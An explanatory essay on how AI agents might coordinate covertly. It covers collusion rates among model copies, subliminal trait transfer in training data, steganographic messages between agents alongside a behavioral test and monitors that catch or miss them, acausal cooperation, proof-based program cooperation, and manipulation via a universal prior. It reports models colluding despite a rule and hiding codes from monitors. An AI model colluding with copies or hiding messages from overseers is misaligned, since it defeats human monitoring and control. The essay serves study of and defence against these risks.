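Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16 and found that collusion did not rise with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Under a rule against sharing, collusion fell as scores rose, but this trend depended on four Claude models that hardly ever broke the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule and colluded in 55% of opportunities without it, so it could coordinate with its copies but obeyed the instruction. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B still colluded in 73% and 62% of opportunities with the rule in place.

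With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across the five models tested in the largest groups, which differed mainly in how often copies posted answers. The researchers tested groups larger than 16 only with open models of up to 32 billion weights, so the results don't show how precedent would affect large groups of the strongest models.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copies of a model can also influence each other through data that seems to have no relevant content. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list, then trained another copy, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Lists from a teacher with harmful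 tendencies made some students give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The trait usually did not pass between models with different starting weights. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change t, and J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jt. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

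s = ηJᵀJt,

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two changes is t·s = η|Jt|², which can't be negative. A small enough step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would respond to changes in another way, and the calculation would give no such guarantee.

Later tests showed that the effect is fragile but not limited to models with identical starting points. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced it to a few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different symbols. Leaving those places out of the training mostly stopped the trait from transferring, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) adapted the method to ordinary written answers and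 found that attitudes could also pass between different models.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait by training on lists the teacher generated, even if the teacher doesn't intend it. Cloud and colleagues found that a model did not pick up the trait when it only read the lists in a prompt, so two running agents can't communicate this way. Developers often train one model on another's output, so they could spread a trait without noticing. But a developer with the same starting weights can train a test copy on the suspect data and see how its behavior changes.

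### Glyph messages

Some people believe that chatbots already have a universal language. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described online communities whose members post chatbot-written messages full of spirals, alchemical symbols and emoji. Some of these posts are supposedly meant for other AI systems to read.

A chatbot given a string of glyphs will often interpret it fluently, but this is poor evidence that the sender meant the same thing. Models have learned what people associate with a flame or a spiral, so two of them may both mention transformation or return even when no message has passed between them. Models can also be confident about codes that don't match, as two were in the Cat and Dog game.

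In a fair test, the sender would encode one of 20 specific statements, such as "the meeting is on Tuesday", and the receiver would pick it from the list without seeing the sender's conversation. A receiver that guessed would be right one time in 20, and right five times in a row once in 3.2 million attempts. The researchers should also shuffle the glyphs. If the receiver still gives the same answer, the order of the glyphs carried no information.

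Even if some glyph messages passed this test, a message that any AI could read would not be secret, because the overseer's AI could read it too. If only a chatbot with a particular conversation history could read it, the language would not be universal, and the partners would be relying on that shared history.

The agents on the German wiki had good reason to make themselves understood by strangers, and they did not turn to glyphs. According to Lütje's figures, 14,340 of the 14,591 archived page versions contain only ASCII characters, the letters, digits and punctuation of a standard English keyboard.

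### Hidden messages, and a test for them

Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one, so that an observer doesn't know it is there. Encryption conceals a message's content but not the fact that someone sent it. Gustavus Simmons gave steganography its standard formulation in 1984 with a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden will carry their letters only if he can read them, so the prisoners have to hide their plans in letters that seem harmless to him.

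Modern language models can hide a message in text that is very hard to tell from ordinary writing, but the sender and receiver still have to use the same method. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats the choice of method as a coordination game, in which independent agents often agree on a type of scheme but rarely on every detail. If two agents had a 70% chance of agreeing on each of five independent details, they would agree on all five only 17% of the time.

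Agents that do share a code may be impossible to catch by reading their messages, so Denamganaï looks at how the receiver behaves. If a message contains a code in its wording, rewording the message without changing its meaning should affect how the intended partner responds, but not how an outsider who doesn't know the code responds.

The test uses records of what the agents saw and did:

1. Take a message that the suspected partner received, and write a paraphrase of it.
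2. Give the partner's recorded prompt to the model several times with the original message and several times with the paraphrase. Measure how far the pattern of its actions changes.
3. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that gets the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.
4. Subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

The measure of change is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between each action's probability after the original message and after the paraphrase. Suppose a seller can only keep or lower its price. If the partner keeps its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% after the paraphrase, the distance is 0.6. If the outsider's figures are 50% and 45%, its distance is 0.05, and the gap between the two distances is 0.55. Denamganaï also subtracts the change that random variation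 alone would produce.

Denamganaï tried the test in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In some versions, one seller used the first letter of its messages to tell another whether to keep or lower its price. The gap was 0.59 when the sellers used only this code, 0.48 when the sender also openly stated an intention that agreed with the code, and 0.53 when the stated intention contradicted it. In three versions without a code, including one in which the sellers colluded openly, the gap was between −0.10 and −0.01.

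An AI monitor that read only the sender's messages reported collusion in none of the 50 markets. Another, which read every seller's messages, falsely reported collusion in nine of the ten markets where there was none. The behavioral test did much better, but it has been tried on only one model and a very simple code. Denamganaï assumes that the colluders don't know about the test.

The test also misses a code that depends on what the sender says rather than how it is worded, because a paraphrase preserves the meaning. For example, two sellers could agree that any remark about the weather means "keep your price". It also cannot detect sellers that share profits and so keep prices high without needing messages.

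In this market the researcher had supplied the code in private instructions, so the sellers had a prior agreement. If two copies had instead arrived at a code because their shared weights made it seem natural, the outsider would probably have followed it too, since it has the same weights. The gap would then be close to zero even though the sellers were using a code. An overseer could still catch them by checking the outsider's score, because an uninvolved seller has no good reason to change its price when only the wording of a message changes.

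## Whether agents can coordinate with no signal at all

An overseer can find hidden messages only if the agents send some. Several researchers have argued that agents could coordinate without sending messages or affecting each other in any way, if each could work out what the other would do. This is called acausal coordination. Schelling's couple in the department store come close to it, but they find out whether they have met. Two civilizations too far apart for light to pass between them would never find out whether they had coordinated.

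### Twenty friends and a letter

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose, without consulting anyone, between cooperating and defecting. As Hofstadter (1985) recounts in *Sanity and Survival*, each person's choice counted as a move against each of the other nineteen, with these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | you get $3 | you get $0 |
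| You defect | you get $5 | you get $1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Defecting pays $2 more against a cooperator and $1 more against a defector, so it pays more whatever the others do. But each player gets only $19 if all twenty defect, compared with $57 if they all cooperate.

Hofstadter thought reasoning should lead everyone to cooperate. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone also settles the dilemma, all good reasoners will reach the same answer. Then either everyone cooperates and gets $57 each, or everyone defects and gets $19 each, and each person prefers $57. Hofstadter called people superrational if they are rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on this, and so on.

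Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Some of the cooperators had not followed Hofstadter's argument. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector.

Sidney Nagel, who defected, objected that his choice would not affect anyone else's. He might as well treat the other answers as fixed, and then defecting pays more. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it brings about. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. Let a be the probability that another player cooperates if you cooperate, and b the probability that they cooperate if you defect. Your expected payoffs against that player are

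cooperating: 3a

defecting: 5b + (1 − b) = 1 + 4b.

With an exact copy of yourself, a is 1 and b is 0, so cooperating earns $3 and defecting earns $1. Suppose instead that the other player is only similar to you and matches your choice with probability r, whichever you choose. Cooperating then earns more on average when r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Hofstadter's argument works only if your decision is evidence about the other person's, beyond what you already knew about people in general. A high match rate is not enough. Suppose 90% of people cooperate out of habit. Two people chosen at random will make the same choice 82% of the time, but if your decision is no evidence about the other person's, they are 90% likely to cooperate whether you cooperate or defect, so a and b are both 0.9. Cooperating then earns $2.70 on average, and defecting earns $4.60.

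A causal decision theorist can accept all these probabilities and still defect. Hofstadter imagined the other players' answers lying on the table in sealed envelopes. Someone who corrects their answer to a division problem from 49 to 39 does not change what is in the envelopes, but now expects to find 39 there. Hofstadter thought that someone who decides to cooperate should likewise expect to find that the others cooperated. The causal theorist replies that cooperating may raise one's expectations about the other answers, but it does not change them or the money they bring.

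Doubt about the others can also undo cooperation among people who accept the argument. In a game invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves those who held back with nothing. Holding back is the better bet only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%, which requires each of them to be about 89% likely to do so. A player who wavers slightly will realize that the others are probably wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter suspected that brighter players would see this sooner.

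### Partners who can never meet

On Earth, people usually know a good deal about each other, so their own choices give them little extra evidence about what others will do. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies superrationality to agents too far away to observe. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many beings who think about such dilemmas much as we do but have different goals.

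Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little of it left. They can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1 unit by their own values, or build a society full of art and science, for a gain of 100 units by the values of beings elsewhere. Far away, someone who cares only about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, each can treat their own decision to promote the other's values as evidence that the other will do the same for them.

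Oesterheld works out a simplified case. Suppose n agents all make the same decision. Each can produce u units of value for itself, or give v units to each of k agents chosen at random. If they all give, any one agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from each giver, so it can expect

n × (k/n) × v = kv.

Giving is therefore better whenever kv is greater than u, no matter how many agents there are. The agents you help don't have to be able to help you, because your benefit comes from others who decide the same way you do.

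Real agents would be linked much more loosely. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of them are not linked to us at all. If that leaves a billion who are, and our cooperating makes each 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. Some links could be negative, so that our cooperating would be evidence of others defecting, but most of a large group can't be opposites of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing.

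These distant agents don't need a common language, and they gain from trade precisely because their values differ. But they need several other things:

- They must decide such questions by similar reasoning. Someone who cooperates because of superrationality learns nothing about people who reject it.
- They must care about what happens in places they will never see.
- They must be able to help with one another's goals, and to guess roughly what those goals are.
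- They must not already know what the others have decided.

Oesterheld illustrates the last condition with a postal worker who reads the players' postcards and tells each of them, with almost perfect accuracy, that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player who believes this gains no further evidence about the others by cooperating. Players who had all committed in advance to ignoring such forecasts would do better, so Oesterheld favours decision theories that follow the policy one would have chosen before hearing the forecast.

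A capable reasoner might still fail the first condition. Human experts disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a person chooses between taking one box and taking two after a reliable predictor has filled them based on its forecast of that choice. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers chose two boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and 20% chose one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to choose two. If all capable reasoners do come to agree on such questions, they may all conclude that they should defect.

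Causal decision theorists accept one version of the idea. Someone who expects to play against copies of themselves made tomorrow has a causal reason to commit tonight to cooperating, since the copies will inherit the commitment. This reason does not extend to distant beings who already exist and were never copied from anyone here.

Researchers now call Oesterheld's proposal evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, work on it has continued, but it is not currently one of the organization's research priorities.

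### Programs that read each other

Reasoning about what another agent would do can be made precise with computer programs. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that both programs can then cooperate in what he called a program equilibrium, where neither person would gain by replacing their own program. His example program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two people who both submit it earn $3 each. If one of them submits a different program instead, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most $1.

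The trouble is that another programmer may write the same rule in other words:

```
Program A: if the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise defect.
Program B: defect, unless the other program's text is the same as mine.
```

Programs A and B follow the same policy, but their texts differ, so both defect and each earns $1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even a comment, which has no effect on how the program runs, is enough to cause this. The program's exact wording therefore works as a convention that both programmers must have agreed on beforehand.

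A program could instead run its opponent to find out what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each run starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld's solution is a program that occasionally cooperates without running its opponent, which eventually ends the chain. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically, even if their code differs.

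*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead. It describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, even though each must first find a proof about the other. The theorem applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

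Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The two programs may have quite different source code.

1. By the way FairBot works, if B is provable, then A is true, and if A is provable, then B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
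3. The system can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot searches for a proof that the other cooperates, finds one and cooperates.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that the last step also assumes the system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. Under the same assumption, no opponent can defect against FairBot and still get it to cooperate.

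The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose two programs each defect if they can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both will defect.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

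| | An exact copy | The same rule in different code | A program that always cooperates | A program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, including two that contradict each other, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common core in which the argument works. Several other assumptions remain:

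- **Readable source code.** Each program must see the other's code and be right that this is the code that will run.
- **A common core of logic.** Arithmetic is enough, but each program must be able to translate the other's code into statements about it.
- **An agreed description of the game.** If one programmer uses the output 1 for cooperating and the other uses it for defecting, a proof that the opponent will print 1 means opposite things to them.
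- **Enough computing time.** A real program has to stop searching at some length of proof. FairBots still cooperate if that limit is high enough, but the search may be impractically long.

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their result means that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code their most artificial assumption. Because of this exchange, FairBots don't coordinate without a signal, since a program's full source code is about as informative a signal as it could send. Distant civilizations would have to infer each other's decision procedures from physics and evolution, and a proof about a guessed procedure would not guarantee how the other civilization would act.

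### Choosing one bargain among many

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case because two similar players have only one attractive outcome. Many other games have several, and Barasz and colleagues leave open how programs like FairBot should choose among them.

Sometimes thinking alike makes coordination harder. In a puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, a trillionaire writes to twenty people and promises a billion dollars to each one who replies, if exactly five do. Identical reasoners can't agree on which five should reply, because nothing distinguishes one reasoner from another. Their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which wins the money about 20% of the time. If each letter carries a different number from 1 to 20, they can win every time, but only if they all choose the same five numbers. There are 15,504 possible sets, and 1 to 5 is an obvious choice for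 people who count from 1.

Bargains are harder because the parties also disagree about which one they would like. Oesterheld imagines three players who share cake without communicating. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. Player 1 starts with one cake of each kind, player 2 with three vanilla cakes and player 3 with one strawberry cake. Many exchanges would benefit everyone, including these two:

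| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the cake each player starts with | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bargain X: player 1 gets one strawberry and two vanilla, player 2 one strawberry, player 3 two vanilla | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Bargain Y: player 1 gets two vanilla, player 2 two strawberry, player 3 two vanilla | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The bargains differ only in whether player 1 sends a strawberry cake to player 2. If player 1 keeps it, player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 is cheating or has a different fair bargain in mind.

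Which bargain has the highest total depends on the scale of each player's numbers, and that scale is arbitrary. The numbers only describe what that player would trade for what. Y has the higher total, 14 to 11, but dividing all of player 2's numbers by ten leaves that player's preferences unchanged and gives X the higher total, 7.4 to 6.8.

Oesterheld considers several ways to put everyone's values on a common scale. One sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This can leave some parties worse off than if they had made no bargain, such as a millionaire who has to spend half her fortune on a beggar's wishes and gets little back. Another gives all parties equal gains, but they must agree on what to measure the gains against and whether those who contribute more should receive more. A third adjusts for how widely each party's values vary across outcomes. Oesterheld leaves the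 choice to further research. As with Wright's combs of frequencies, each proposal has a rationale, and having several means that strangers might choose different ones.

Distant agents with different bargains in mind get no feedback that would reveal the mismatch, so they have no chance to revise their first guess, whereas two neighbours would soon notice and could discuss it. Oesterheld adds that distant agents cannot rely on conventions such as driving on the right.

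Agents can still benefit from an arrangement despite a mismatch, however. Those who can't interact physically often affect each other's goals separately, so each can do some good whatever the others do. If player 2 sends player 1 a vanilla cake, player 1 benefits even if player 3 has misunderstood the arrangement. The exceptions are goals such as having a certain theorem proved somewhere in the universe. A second proof adds nothing to such a goal, and everyone might leave the work to someone else.

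### Norms that strangers might find separately

Strangers may find it easier to agree on rough norms than on exact weights. Oesterheld suggests rules of thumb such as helping others when they gain much and you lose little, preferring actions that serve many values at once, and not spending resources on fights in which the two sides' efforts cancel out. In 2023 the mathematician Andrew Critch made a related argument, which he called "acausal normalcy". He proposed that civilizations reflecting on one another would arrive at broadly acceptable norms, such as respect for boundaries, and that ordinary moral reasoning is a reasonable guide to them.

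The case for such norms is that they are short and could benefit very different parties. A rule against destroying what others value for little gain does not depend on anyone's scale of utility or on who owns how much. Membranes, skins and fences suggest that living things often have boundaries to respect.

A rough norm is easier to agree on than a precise one partly because it leaves more questions open. Two civilizations may both resolve to respect boundaries and still disagree about whether a boundary surrounds an individual, a family or a whole ecosystem. Both may want to help when it takes little effort, and each may misjudge what the other would count as help. There is also little evidence that human moral reasoning is typical, since we have only one species to observe. Even within that species, when Hofstadter gave twenty of his friends a much simpler problem, they split 14 to 6.

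### Influence through a universal prior

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how distant agents might influence someone who never intended to deal with them. The target is a predictor that uses a universal prior. It considers every program for some universal machine, gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far. It then predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

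Some short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules produce very rich patterns. Christiano's argument continues as follows:

1. In some of these simulated universes, beings with goals evolve and come to understand their own physics.
2. They realize that someone elsewhere may be using a universal prior to make important decisions.
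3. They work out which places in their universe a short program would be most likely to read off as its output, and take control of those places.
4. They write accurate predictions there for as long as it takes to keep their weight, and then a false one when it will sway a decision in their favour.

A program that straightforwardly predicts a camera's images must specify the laws of physics and the camera's location in a vast universe. Christiano thinks the manipulators' program could be shorter, because a simple universe takes few bits to describe and its inhabitants find the important predictors themselves.

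Which program is shorter depends on the machine. Suppose that on the predictor's machine the honest program takes 500 bits and the manipulators' program takes 470. The manipulators' program then starts with 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as much weight. On a machine where describing the manipulators' universe takes 60 more bits, their program takes 530 bits, and the honest program starts with about a billion times as much weight instead. The invariance theorem easily allows a shift of that size.

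The manipulators must also guess which machine the predictor uses. They can narrow the search to machines on which their own physics has a short description, because they can affect the predictions only if their universe is simple on the predictor's machine. In a later illustration, Christiano imagines them simulating huge numbers of civilizations to learn which machines are popular. If one civilization in a million uses a certain kind, singling it out takes about 20 bits. The manipulators' measure of simplicity therefore doesn't have to match the predictor's exactly, but the more the two differ, the less weight the manipulators have in the predictions.

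A critic of the argument objects that the manipulators can't know how to write their message, because the rules that run their universe are separate from the rules that turn it into output, and nothing they observe reveals the output rules. Consider a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing. The instructions can be set in 3⁸⁰ ways, so identifying the right set takes about 127 bits. For every machine that outputs 1 when a certain event occurs, an equally simple machine outputs 0.

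Christiano answers that the manipulators don't need to be certain, because they can try many output channels at once. He adds that the honest program also depends on luck, since very few output rules read from one particular camera. The dispute is over whether beings who are trying to be read have better odds than a camera that nobody designed for the purpose. Neither side has calculated those odds for any actual machine.

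No actual predictor faces exactly this threat, because no computer can calculate a universal prior. A practical approximation has limited time, and would probably have to drop any program that simulates billions of years of history before making its first prediction.
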